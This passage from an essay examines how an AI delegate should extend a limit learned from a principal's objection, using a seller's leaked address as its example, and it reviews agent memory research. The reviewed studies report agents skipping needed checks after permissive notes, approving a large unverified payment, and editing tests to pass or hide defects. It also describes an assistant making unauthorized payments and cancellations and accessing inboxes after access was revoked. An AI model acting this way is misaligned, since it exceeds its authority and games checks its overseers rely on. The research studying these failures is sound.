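The last column is each prior divided by the number of people covered (0.2, 0.01 and 0.005), then divided by the total of those results, 0.215. If the limit covered all fifty strangers, a random draw would have picked this buyer only one time in fifty, so the fact that it did strongly favors the limit that covers only this buyer.

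The delegate would act in opposite ways under the two columns. If the example merely occurred, the limit covers the next stranger with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and a courier with probability 0.3. If someone drew the example from the cases the limit covers, those probabilities are 0.07 and 0.02.

### Who picked the example

For an ordinary objection, the column of unchanged priors is the right one. The case arose because the buyer wrote and the delegate sent him the address, not because the seller chose this buyer as an example of the people his limit covers. The probability of that happening depended on who wanted a keyboard and how the delegate worked. The delegate didn't know about the limit, so the limit's scope had no effect on this probability, which is therefore the same under all three hypotheses and cancels out of Bayes' rule.

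People draw this distinction too, though not strongly. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, give the example of a branch lying across one of two hiking paths, which is probably debris but may be a signal if a friend has recently gone ahead. They repeated an experiment in which people learned an invented word from three objects of the same narrow kind. Either a teacher who knew the word pointed to the objects, or the learner was shown one and guessed the other two. In the original study of 14 adults, learners who had guessed extended the word to a wider range of objects, by a difference of 1.49 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.01 to 2.97). Lewis and Frank's first attempt, with 195 people in the analysis, found a difference of 0.17, which could have been chance. Their five experiments together confirmed the effect but found it to be much smaller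 than the original estimate.

The argument for keeping the priors has exceptions. Suppose the delegate sent the address to five people, and the seller read all five conversations and complained about one. He chose which case to object to, so his silence about the other four suggests a narrow limit. He also chooses his words, even when he doesn't choose the incident. "You gave that *man* my address" and "You gave a *stranger* my address" describe the same event, but a seller who says "stranger" has chosen the description he thinks matters.

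Navarro and colleagues account for doubt about where an example came from by letting θ be the probability that it was strongly sampled. In the seller's case, P(*x* | *h*) then becomes (1 − θ)/60 + θ/|*h*|. With θ at 0.01, the probability of "this buyer only" rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and with θ at 0.1 it reaches 0.63. A delegate that only slightly suspects the principal chose the example to teach it something could therefore adopt a very narrow reading. In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues found that most people behaved as if they assumed a mixture of the two kinds of sampling, and that the mixture varied widely from person to person.

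The example's prior of 0.2 is also too high for "this buyer only". The seller had never heard of the buyer, so he could hardly have had a limit about him in particular, unless something in the buyer's messages would have put him off. If the seller objects again about a second stranger, that rules out "this buyer only" whatever the sampling. The probabilities for "all strangers" and "everyone" become 0.625 and 0.375, but by then another stranger knows where the seller lives.

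### Where the priors come from

If an objection does not change the relative chances of the three limits, its scope depends mostly on what the delegate already knows. Other people's choices are one source of that knowledge. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it which data to share with which tools. Participants' decisions depended on the context, but each person was consistent within a context and often agreed with other participants. A model that combined a person's earlier decisions with those of similar people predicted 85.1 percent of new decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9 percent with no history for the person, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8 percent.

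So a delegate needn't start from nothing with a new seller, and a few of the seller's own choices help considerably. But *PrivacySIM* (2026), which describes the same study, reports that the same person would share a type of data, such as location, with one app but not another, and that few requests got the same answer from everyone. A delegate therefore can't assume that a seller who shares information freely with his courier firm would do the same with buyers. The participants were also deciding about apps in a fictional future, not about people coming to their homes.

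A delegate can also use the limits a principal already has to judge what a new one covers. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people saw a single violation, where someone intentionally caused an outcome, and concluded that the rule forbade causing the outcome but allowed letting it happen. The paper's explanation is that most rules people learn have this form, so they expect it of new ones. Its own three studies indicate that people can learn such expectations from examples of violations. A delegate that made the same assumption about the address would stop sending it but leave up a listing whose map showed the building. If the seller had earlier complained about a photo that showed his street sign, the delegate would have reason to expect he minds the disclosure however it happens.

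People tend to read rules more widely than the strong-sampling calculation suggests. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island inhabited by one or two invented groups. The adults saw four ribbon-wearing islanders from one group marked as breaking a rule. If there was a second group, some of its members also wore ribbons. Participants then judged whether the rule applied to these ribbon-wearers and to a visitor from elsewhere. Of the usable responses, 54 percent limited the rule to the four islanders' group when that group made up 20 percent of the island, compared with 43 percent when it made up 80 percent.

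Group size affected responses in the direction strong sampling predicts, but by less. Four draws from a fifth of the island favor the narrow rule by 5^4, or 625, to 1, yet nearly half the responses extended the rule beyond that group. Partington and colleagues' statistical model also predicted narrower readings than people gave. The study was about who must follow a rule, whereas a delegate has to work out which people it must follow the rule with. Still, a seller who says "don't give out my address" probably expects any listener to know that he doesn't mean only Usman.

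### What a stated reason adds

Partington and colleagues note that outside the law people rarely spell out a rule's full scope, and that young children mostly hear "no!" and "don't!" A seller who gives a reason for his objection gives the delegate much more evidence of how far it reaches.

| Later case | "Strangers should not know where I live" | "I was not home" |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger wants to collect a lamp while the seller is in | Refuse | Allow |
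| A friend wants to collect a lamp while the seller is out | Allow | Refuse |
| A stranger in another city asks for a return address | Refuse | Allow |
| A stranger offers to meet at a café when the seller is free | Allow | Allow |

The two reasons explain the anger at Usman's visit equally well, but they lead to the same conclusion in only one of these four cases. One is about what strangers know and still applies after the sale, while the other is about whether anyone will be there to open the door.

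The reason someone gives for an objection can be incomplete. A seller who has just read that a buyer waited outside his home for twenty minutes will naturally mention that he was out, and may realize only later that he wouldn't have wanted the buyer there anyway. It is therefore safer for the delegate to use a reason to extend a limit than to narrow one. If the seller says, "Never give out my address. I wasn't even home!", the delegate can reasonably conclude that it shouldn't invite friends round while he is out either. But it should check with him before concluding that the ban on giving out his address applies only when he is out.

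### Rules and cases

Courts have to decide how far a single ruling reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* uses the case of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. The ruling might apply to drinks, to anything people consume, to any article for human use, or to anything that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The facts fit all of these, and later courts choose between them by looking at the reasoning in the judgment. Usman's visit can also be interpreted narrowly or broadly. The seller may be protecting his home address, any place where people can find him, or any fact about him that a stranger could misuse.

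*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who also have to choose between rules that fit the earlier cases equally well. A judge chooses by considering justice, policy or principle, and then gives reasons that guide later judges. Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that lawmakers can't settle every case in advance because they don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. A seller writing a mandate has both problems, but his delegate can still ask him what he wants, so it has less excuse than a judge for choosing a rule by its own sense of justice.

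A court bound by an earlier ruling must either follow it or distinguish it by showing that the new case differs in a way that matters. According to the Encyclopedia, a court that distinguishes the ruling must narrow it in a way that keeps all the original conditions and still supports the original result. On one account of precedent, the court also can't distinguish the new case by a fact that was present in the earlier one, because that would imply that the earlier court got it wrong.

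These requirements suit a delegate well. Suppose the seller's objection has produced the rule "don't give my address to anyone I haven't approved," and a courier the seller booked himself then asks for the address. The delegate can distinguish the case by adding "unless I arranged the visit," since the amended rule would still have kept the address from Usman. It can't base an exception on the pickup location on file or the "Allow Always" setting, because both were in place when it sent Usman the address, and the seller objected anyway.

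Two cases always differ in some way, though, and a delegate trying to close a sale will tend to find a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals for restraining courts. One would let them draw only the distinctions the earlier court would have drawn, and the other would add a presumption against drawing any. In practice, courts follow neither. A delegate should follow both, because it can ask the person who made the ruling, which a court usually can't do.

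The comparison also shows that only the seller may change the rule. He can drop his limit tomorrow without giving a reason, because people don't normally treat their own past decisions as binding. The delegate is like a lower court, which may distinguish a higher court's decision but cannot overrule it.

A written rule is easier to check than a remembered case, but a bare rule such as "ask before sharing the address" leaves out the facts the delegate needs to judge whether a new case is really different. The delegate should therefore store the incident and the seller's own words with the rule. *The Memory Trap* (2026) recommends something similar for permissions, with notes that record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission.

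### When to act, ask or refuse

Once the delegate has a probability *p* that the limit covers the new case, it still has to choose what to do. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes a simple policy for phone apps that request data. The phone should grant access when appropriate, deny it when inappropriate, and ask the user only when the right choice is unclear.

To put numbers on this, the delegate needs to know how bad each mistake is. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the seller loses 100 from a violation, 2 from a question, and 20 from a needless refusal. The expected loss is then 100*p* if the delegate acts and 20(1 − *p*) if it refuses. If it asks, the loss is 2, assuming he answers promptly and means what he says.

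Acting is better than asking when 100*p* is below 2, so when *p* is below 0.02. Refusing is better than asking when 20(1 − *p*) is below 2, so when *p* is above 0.9. Between those values the delegate should ask. The probabilities from the earlier example give these expected costs:

| Who wants the address | Chance that the limit applies | Act | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another stranger | 0.8 | 80 | 2 | 4 |
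| A courier | 0.3 | 30 | 2 | 14 |

The delegate should ask in both cases. It should also ask if it wrongly treats the objection as a chosen example and puts the two chances at 0.07 and 0.023. The dispute about sampling matters when the seller can't be reached, because the delegate must then either act or refuse, and the break-even point between those is *p* = 1/6. It would refuse both people if it used the higher pair of estimates and give both the address if it used the lower pair.

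That break-even point has a worse problem, which is that a buyer can move it. If he offers so much that a needless refusal would cost 500, acting becomes better than refusing for any *p* below 500/600, or about 0.83, and the other stranger gets the address. The delegate has again put a price on a side constraint. As long as it can ask, this doesn't happen. The threshold for acting depends only on the costs of a question and a violation, so it stays at 0.02, and a spectacular offer gets the buyer a question to the seller instead of an address. The delegate should keep to that threshold when the seller doesn't answer, and tell the buyer that it will confirm the pickup place later. (If the harm can't be undone, the figure of 100 may be far too low.)

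Even with good predictions, a delegate would still need to ask under these assumptions, because it should send the address only when the chance of a violation is below 2 percent. Wu and colleagues' model was right 94.4 percent of the time when it answered only where it was most confident. The other 5.6 percent were errors, though some of them were needless refusals.

Each additional question burdens the seller more. If a question now counts as a loss of 10, the delegate should act below 0.1 and refuse above 0.5, so it would refuse the stranger and still ask about the courier. If the loss is above about 16.7, asking is never the best choice.

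The delegate can ask fewer questions by asking about future cases along with the current one: "May I give this buyer your address, and should I ask about the next one?" *PrivacySIM* lists the four answers available to participants in Wu and colleagues' study: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share. Muse offered Robb only "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". A seller who picks "always" for one polite buyer may not be thinking of the other 49 strangers, so the delegate should state whom the answer will cover.

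### Wide rules and narrow rules

A seller who has just found a stranger at his door will want the delegate to apply his objection broadly. If it applied only to that stranger, he could have to object fifty times a year, each time after another person had his address. He would also miss some violations, because he doesn't read every conversation. When a violation is five times as bad as a needless refusal, a delegate that can't ask should lean toward refusing.

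On the other hand, a buyer has to learn where to collect the keyboard. A delegate that refuses everyone won't sell much, and the seller may not find out why, because buyers who are turned away usually go elsewhere without complaining. The seller can object to a violation but won't know about a lost sale unless the delegate reports it. A delegate that learns only from objections will therefore add limits and widen them, but never narrow them. Current models may already tend to apply remembered preferences too broadly. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), eight models applied a stored preference both where it fitted and where it didn't in 71 to 92 percent of scored pairs of answers.

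Much of this disagreement goes away if the delegate uses the wide reading to decide when to stop and ask, and the narrow one to decide when to refuse. In the example, only the buyer the seller complained about is above the 0.9 threshold for refusal. If anyone else wants the address, the delegate asks the seller first. The delegate should also report its refusals, for instance "Turned away two buyers who wanted to collect from your home," so the seller can object to excessive caution too.

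### Exceptions, expiry and withdrawal

If the seller says, "You can give Anna the address," he has made an exception, and the argument about sampling now favors a narrow reading. He chose Anna as the example himself, which is evidence that he means her in particular. With the same priors and group sizes as before, the chance that the exception covers only her is about 0.93. If he had instead said yes when the delegate asked about Anna, his answer would be much weaker evidence of the exception's scope. In both cases the delegate should ask again before giving the address to someone else, because the chance that the permission doesn't cover that person is well above 2 percent.

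Limits and permissions should also expire differently. The permission to give Anna the address ends when she has collected her purchase, unless the seller says otherwise. His limit on giving it to strangers has no such end. If he moves house, the limit should cover his new address, because he was protecting his home, not a particular street number. Other limits, such as "no pickups this week, I'm away," end when the reason for them does. When the delegate isn't sure, it can compare the circumstances of the new request with those of the earlier one, a test that *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* suggests for phones. If they have changed, it shouldn't simply reuse the old decision.

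Changing a preference is different from withdrawing it. If the seller replaces "no pickups at home" with "pickups at home on Saturdays only," the delegate has a new rule to follow. If he says, "Forget what I told you about pickups," he has removed the old rule without supplying another. In their memory system HabitusMem, Lu and colleagues treat such a withdrawal as a restriction on using the record, which may still be true. The delegate therefore shouldn't treat a withdrawn limit as permission. It should return to what it knew before the rule existed, including that many people mind sharing their home address.

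Only the principal can withdraw a limit. If the principal is a seller, a buyer's message saying "he told me it's fine" doesn't withdraw it, and neither does the seller's silence about one pickup. The hardest case may be a seller who snaps, "Stop asking me about pickups!" He may mean that the delegate can now arrange them freely, or that it should turn them all down. The delegate needs to ask him once more which he means, and it should offer him both options.

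## How far lessons spread in current language-model agents

A seller who tells his delegate "Stop asking me about pickups!" hasn't given it permission to sell his car without asking. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether language models can make this kind of distinction. The models mostly apply lessons too widely. The extent depends on the model, who wrote the lesson down, and whether anything checks that the lesson applies before the model acts.

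### Feedback that names its own scope

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, made the first clear measurement (the title is short for reinforcement learning from verbal feedback). They used 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which came from GPT-4. Each was meant for some situations only. One told the model to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and nothing else. They tested each piece on three kinds of prompt:

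- In-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, such as a request to write a basic queue in Python.
- Near-scope prompts, which look similar but fall outside it, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- Out-of-scope prompts, which have nothing to do with it, such as a question about when the Haitian Revolution began.

If a seller objects to strangers getting his address, the next stranger's request for it would be in scope. A courier's request would be near the scope, and a question about the keyboard's battery would be far outside it.

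The obvious approach is to put the feedback in the prompt and tell the model to apply it only where it fits. With this approach, Mistral-7B, the small open model in the experiments, followed the feedback well but also changed its answers to prompts where the feedback didn't fit. Stephan and colleagues' alternative, C3PO, retrains the model in four steps.

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of prompt that the feedback might concern, and writes in-scope and near-scope prompts of each kind. The out-of-scope prompts come from an existing dataset.
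2. The model answers all of them as it normally would.
3. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches it to prefer the revised answers on in-scope prompts and to keep its old answers everywhere else.

The training minimizes the sum

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope)

The first term falls as training raises the probability of the revised answers relative to the originals. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, fall as the model becomes more likely to repeat its old answers where nothing should change.

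| Method | Gain in following the feedback, in scope | Change in behavior, near and out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A gain of 1 would mean that every new answer followed the feedback much better than the old one. The last column counts changes in either direction, so some of the change may be chance variation between two answers. Compared with prompting, C3PO had about a sixth less gain and about 70 percent less unwanted change. Having the model reason first reduced both values by similar proportions, which suggests that it made the model less likely to use the feedback at all.

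C3PO still relies on GPT-4 to decide which situations the feedback covers. If GPT-4 had misjudged whether it covers couriers, the model would have been trained to make the same mistake. The feedback in these tests also stated when it applied, unlike an objection such as "You gave that man my address!"

### Widening while writing and while acting

By 2026 many agents wrote their lessons down as notes and read them again in later sessions. A lesson can therefore become too broad either when the agent writes the note or when it reads it later. *The Memory Trap* defines both cases. Let *H* be the conversation in which the agent learned something and *m* the memory it keeps. The set sc(*H*) contains the situations to which the lesson applies, and sc(*m*) contains those that the memory's wording covers.

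- Write-time overgeneralization happens when sc(*m*) contains situations outside sc(*H*). The seller says "You can give Anna the address," and the delegate notes "Happy to share his address."
- Read-time overgeneralization happens when the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets. The delegate correctly notes that the seller let Anna have the address, and then gives it to Ben.

If the agent keeps the raw transcript instead of a note, the two sets are the same, so any unwarranted act must come from how the agent reads the transcript. Comparing notes with transcripts therefore helps show whether an error came from writing the note or from reading it.

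In the main experiment, agents did 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user pushed back with one of six phrasings, for instance "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. That made 120 combinations of chore and phrasing for each model.

The agents then faced 300 simulated high-stakes scenarios in new sessions. In 200 of them, looking at the details gave the agent a reason to check with the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal a problem. A model judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, and the median was 2 for the chores and 9 for the scenarios. The agents had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions.

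Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the needed check in under 1 percent of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the set of scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to push through a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 questioned the request in all ten runs without memory, but sent the money in all ten when it had a note from an earlier task in which it deleted some benchmark results.

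The chores all involved code, but the notes were about as harmful outside coding. The table gives the rates for the 100 everyday-life scenarios in which the agent should have asked the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
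| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The strongest model, Fable 5, was nearly immune, so this failure may be disappearing. But newer models weren't always safer. In another experiment, agents learned from ten legitimate repairs to update outdated software tests. They then faced tasks they could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. Notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent and Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points, while Fable 5's again barely changed.

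Much of the widening happened when the models wrote their notes. A model judge compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion up to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people. It rated 93 percent of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote in one note, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions."

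Even a remark about speed usually became a general policy in the notes. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here" and never mentioned confirmation, only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that task. With those notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the needed check in 51 to 72 percent of runs.

All these notes record permissions rather than prohibitions. The user objects to being asked, and the lesson loosens the limits on the agent. The rates above therefore can't predict what a delegate would do with a prohibition such as "never give out my address," which would lead to needless refusals if it spread too far. They apply fairly directly to "Stop asking me about pickups!", which a delegate could easily save as "doesn't want to be asked."

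The scenarios were also built to expose the failure, and the software always loaded the note, whether or not a real memory system would have found it. The rates show how far a lesson can spread but provide little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Lessons from a bad outcome

The closest evidence on regret reports comes from a different experiment in *The Memory Trap*. Users told the agent about a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam or a report that someone had approved without checking, and were frustrated that people had reassured them instead of correcting them. Five Claude models each wrote ten "rigor notes" (the researchers' term) about these conversations. About 92 percent of the notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work.

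In later sessions, the user asked for comments on an argument. Two different models had confirmed beforehand that forty of the arguments were sound. Opus 4.7 asserted a flaw in about 1 percent of these without memory and in about 60 percent with a rigor note. The rate rose from 4 percent or less to 65 percent for Sonnet 5, 54 percent for Fable 5 and 46 percent for Opus 4.8. It rose only slightly for GPT-5.6, the only model tested from another company. In one case, Opus 4.7 without memory praised a business argument for rejecting a false choice. With a note from a student who wanted strict grading, it called the same move a straw man.

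The notes did make the agents worse judges. Someone who asks for strictness should get more criticism, but the scoring counted only claims that the reasoning was flawed, not mere doubts about it. This is the only experiment here in which a lesson that should make an agent more careful clearly spread too far. The notes also affected Fable 5, which had been mostly unaffected by the permission notes.

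These users regretted relying on feedback from other people, and the agent itself had made no mistake. A principal's regret report would instead concern something the delegate did. Still, if a seller complains that a buyer never turned up, the delegate could plausibly start to find every buyer suspicious.

### One preference in two situations

The benchmark PairPref, by Lu and colleagues, contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which a user makes the same request, but his preference should decide the answer in only one. The pairs are built on 45 preferences about things like food, films and routines. Suppose a user who likes very spicy food asks what to order. His taste should decide the answer when he is eating alone, but not when he is sharing his bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

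The eight models got both situations right in 24 to 66 percent of pairs when they chose from four ready-made replies, but in only 4 to 18 percent when they wrote their own answers. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing these ranges directly because the scoring differs. But even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both of its written answers 72 to 92 percent of the time.

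One user drinks only hand-poured coffee, but his prepaid wristband has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when choosing from ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told him to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later. A delegate that can pick the right policy from a list may therefore still fail to follow it when it writes to a buyer.

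Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as "X if you're alone, Y if you have company." Excluding them makes sense in a test of judgment, but a delegate unsure of a limit's scope should often leave the choice to its principal. They also tested only preferences, not side constraints.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test among its five tasks on whether remembered preferences sway an agent too much. In its example, a user who always takes the cheapest transport is now traveling with tired parents and has to consider someone's bad knee, so the agent should suggest an accessible route. The agent had access to either the whole earlier conversation, about ten turns long, or what a memory system retrieved from it. The table shows four of the seven systems, with two models.

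| Source of the memory | Qwen3-8B: correct | Qwen3-8B: followed the old preference | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: correct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: followed the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 70.0% | 24.7% | 79.0% | 17.0% |
| A-Mem | 53.1% | 35.0% | 83.0% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 13.3% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% |
| LightMem | 13.7% | 23.3% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| SuperMemory | 34.7% | 57.0% | 74.3% | 19.0% |

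With Qwen3-8B, Mem0 and LightMem barely changed how often the model followed the old preference, and roughly 60 percent of the answers were wrong in some other way. These results don't support Xiang and colleagues' explanation that the collapse under the two systems was a failure to control the influence of memory. Perhaps the systems didn't retrieve the facts about the new situation, which were also part of the conversation. The small model did overgeneralize with SuperMemory, following the old preference in more than half of cases.

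DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger model, followed the preference in 15 to 22 percent of cases with every memory system, including the three not shown. The choice of system made little difference to how far a preference spread for this model.

### Between work and personal life

The two benchmarks above gave agents the preference, or at least the conversation containing it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let agents learn from users' reactions over a simulated four months. They based four users on renamed television characters and gave each user settings for 14 habits of the agent, such as whether it asks before acting or sends unrequested reminders. Each habit had separate settings for work and personal life, and these differed in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and habit.

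Over 99 sessions, the users showed their preferences only by reacting to what the agent did. The agent had to choose a setting in new tasks. For the 18 combinations that differed, it scored a point only if it chose the right setting in both contexts.

| What the agent had | Any setting correct | Both contexts correct | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
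| A file of its own notes | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Three retrieval-based systems | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| The right setting, stated outright | About 99% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Keeping notes made the agents better at choosing settings in general, but no better at keeping work and personal settings separate. In 26.9 percent of the combinations where work and personal settings differed, they applied one context's setting to the other. Their rate of keeping the two separate fell from 21.8 to 14.4 percent, but with only 18 combinations, the fall could easily be chance.

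Li and colleagues traced one of the errors to a personal session in which a user asked the agent to handle one task at a time. The agent recorded this in its file as part of a general protocol rather than as a preference for personal sessions. At work, the user wanted related topics organized together, but the agent recorded a later correction there only as an exception for closely related items. With three of the four models, the agent kept handling the related work topics one at a time in every repeat.

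The retrieval-based systems had the opposite problem. They search a store of past messages or extracted memories for whatever resembles the current request. They retrieved a preference that applied to the decision in only 7 of 334 sampled decisions, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. One user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. All four systems had stored the objection, but only the file showed it to the agent at the next such decision. With the other three, the agent chose to keep reaching out. A delegate that overlooked a seller's objection in this way would be undergeneralizing.

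The last column of the table is also relevant to regret reports. Five times per user, something the agent did turned out badly, and the user changed one setting as a result, for instance by requiring confirmation from then on. Agents with a file got the setting right both before and after the change only a quarter of the time, so a bad outcome can fail to change the behavior that led to it.

### Old corrections on look-alike tasks

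In *COUNTERMEM*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) studied corrections that a computer can verify. Their agents write code, database queries and mathematical proofs. When an action fails, the system tries up to four small edits from the same starting point and tests each one. If an edit helps, the system stores the old action, the new one, the test results and a condition for reusing the correction.

Suppose a user asks for people aged at least 18, but the agent's query finds only those older than 18. The stored correction changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" if the request includes the boundary. That change would be wrong for a later request for people strictly over 18, even though the two requests look almost the same.

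The system succeeded 49.8 percent of the time on 60 look-alike tasks of this kind, compared with 36.4 percent for ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores general strategies without such a condition. Using a stored record made the outcome worse 11.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent for ReasoningBank.

Pu and colleagues then removed only the conditions. Harmful use rose from 11.8 to 34.2 percent on look-alike tasks, but only from 4.2 to 6.1 percent on ordinary tasks. So a lesson without its conditions can seem fine for a long time, until the agent meets a case that only superficially resembles the first one.

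The result has two qualifications. The researchers generated each look-alike task so that the stored condition would be false, which gave the conditions the best possible chance to help. The system also used the conditions to filter out records before the model saw them, and it showed the conditions to the model. The researchers removed both uses at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

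### Whether writing the scope down is enough

| Study | What the agent had to go on | Where a lesson went too far |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and colleagues | The user's words, including the scope | Acting |
| *The Memory Trap*, transcripts | The full conversation | Acting |
| *The Memory Trap*, notes | The agent's own note | Writing, then acting |
| Lu and colleagues | A correct preference, supplied by the researchers | Acting |
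| Xiang and colleagues | The conversation, or what a system retrieved | Acting |
| Li and colleagues | A file of notes | Writing, in the case they traced |
| Pu and colleagues | A tested correction with its conditions | Acting, more often without the conditions |

Better notes would help, since Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 committed fewer unsafe acts with the transcript than with the note in nearly every category of scenario. The gap was wider in the test-repair experiment, where some agents later rewrote correct tests that had caught real defects. Sonnet 5 hid 82 percent of the defects with its own notes and under 1 percent with the transcripts. In the notes, "this test was outdated" had become a general instruction to fix the test.

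But a narrow note isn't enough. In *The Memory Trap*, notes that the judge rated at or below the middle of the breadth scale still led to unsafe acts 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest notes. Stephan and colleagues' feedback explicitly stated its scope, but the model still applied it outside that scope. Lu and colleagues tried instructions explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the case at hand. The five models that completed the free-answer test with these instructions still used the preference in both situations in 54 to 86 percent of pairs.

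General prompts to be cautious also have side effects. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it resisted misleading memories better in some tests, but its score fell by 13 to 21 points on tasks where it should have used the user's preferences. Asking it "Are you sure?" made most results worse.

By contrast, the agents in Li and colleagues' study chose correctly almost every time when they were told which setting applied, and Pu and colleagues' conditions prevented much of the harm on look-alike tasks. In both studies, something other than the acting model at least partly decided whether the lesson applied. Models seem to handle a lesson much better when that decision has already been made than when they have to make it while writing an answer.

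A delegate's software could therefore decide scope in a separate step before the model drafts its message to the buyer. That step should check whether a remembered preference applies to the situation, because checking only whether it is relevant rules out too little. A filter that Lu and colleagues built judged the preference relevant in both situations in 98.6 percent of pairs, because a taste for spicy food, for example, is relevant to any dinner. When the same filter judged whether the preference applied, it separated the two situations about as well as the best model did in the multiple-choice test. That is still far from reliable, so the software should ask the principal before relying on a remembered permission for an act that can't be undone, as *The Memory Trap* suggests.

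### A prohibition and a new counterpart

None of these studies tests what Robb's complaint required. In such a test, a delegate would disclose something to one counterpart, the principal would object, and researchers would measure what the delegate did when a different counterpart asked. PairPref comes closest to testing the change of person. In 296 of its pairs the recommendation is for somebody else, and in 205 the user is with different people. But these people are on the user's side, and none of them gains if the assistant forgets what it learned.

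Existing results don't settle whether a delegate will apply a prohibition too broadly or too narrowly. The rigor notes suggest that the delegate would overextend it and refuse the courier along with the strangers. Other findings suggest that the delegate wouldn't apply it widely enough. Li and colleagues examined wrong choices in combinations that differed between contexts or changed over time, and most matched what the model would have done with no memory. A delegate tends to help the sale along, and a limit on sharing an address works against that tendency. In the TellOnce experiments, agents often broke rules they could see at the time. The same delegate could well make both mistakes, refusing a courier who asks plainly but giving the address to a stranger who pushes for it.

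A useful test would start with a single objection about one buyer and then present the delegate with a second stranger, a buyer the seller has approved, a courier he has booked, and a stranger who claims to have his permission. It would need to count disclosures, needless refusals and questions separately, because a delegate that turned away the courier would otherwise get the same accuracy score as one that gave another stranger the address.

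## Violations that cannot be undone

A delegate that learns a limit from an objection has already crossed it. This may be an acceptable way to learn limits on low prices or clumsy messages. But if the delegate has sent a stranger its principal's home address, an objection can only stop it from giving the address to later buyers. The stranger still knows it. This is an irreversible violation, one whose harm no later objection, refund or apology can remove.

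### Which harms last

| Kind of harm | What a remedy can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The sum, through a refund | The time spent getting it back |
| Binding commitments | The earlier position, if the delegate withdraws in time | Losses to anyone who has relied on the deal |
| Disclosed information | Some safety, for instance through a new phone number | Whatever people already know |
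| Reputation | An account or a rating | Deals lost in the meantime |
| Relationships | Some trust, through an apology | A friend or client who stays wary |
| Harm to the counterpart | Compensation | A wasted evening or a missed chance |

Money is usually the easiest thing to restore. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays posts by users of Instinct, an AI assistant that can book and pay for things. One man paid a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant reservation he had not authorized. Whoever received the fee could refund it. Another user asked about a flight's cancellation terms, and Instinct cancelled the flight. An airline might reinstate such a ticket, but not if it has already sold the last seat.

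Disclosed information is harder to deal with. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, describes Instinct sending emails without consent and continuing to access inboxes after users had revoked its access. Nobody can make a recipient forget an email. A user can replace a leaked phone number, but a seller whose address was leaked would have to move house to change it.

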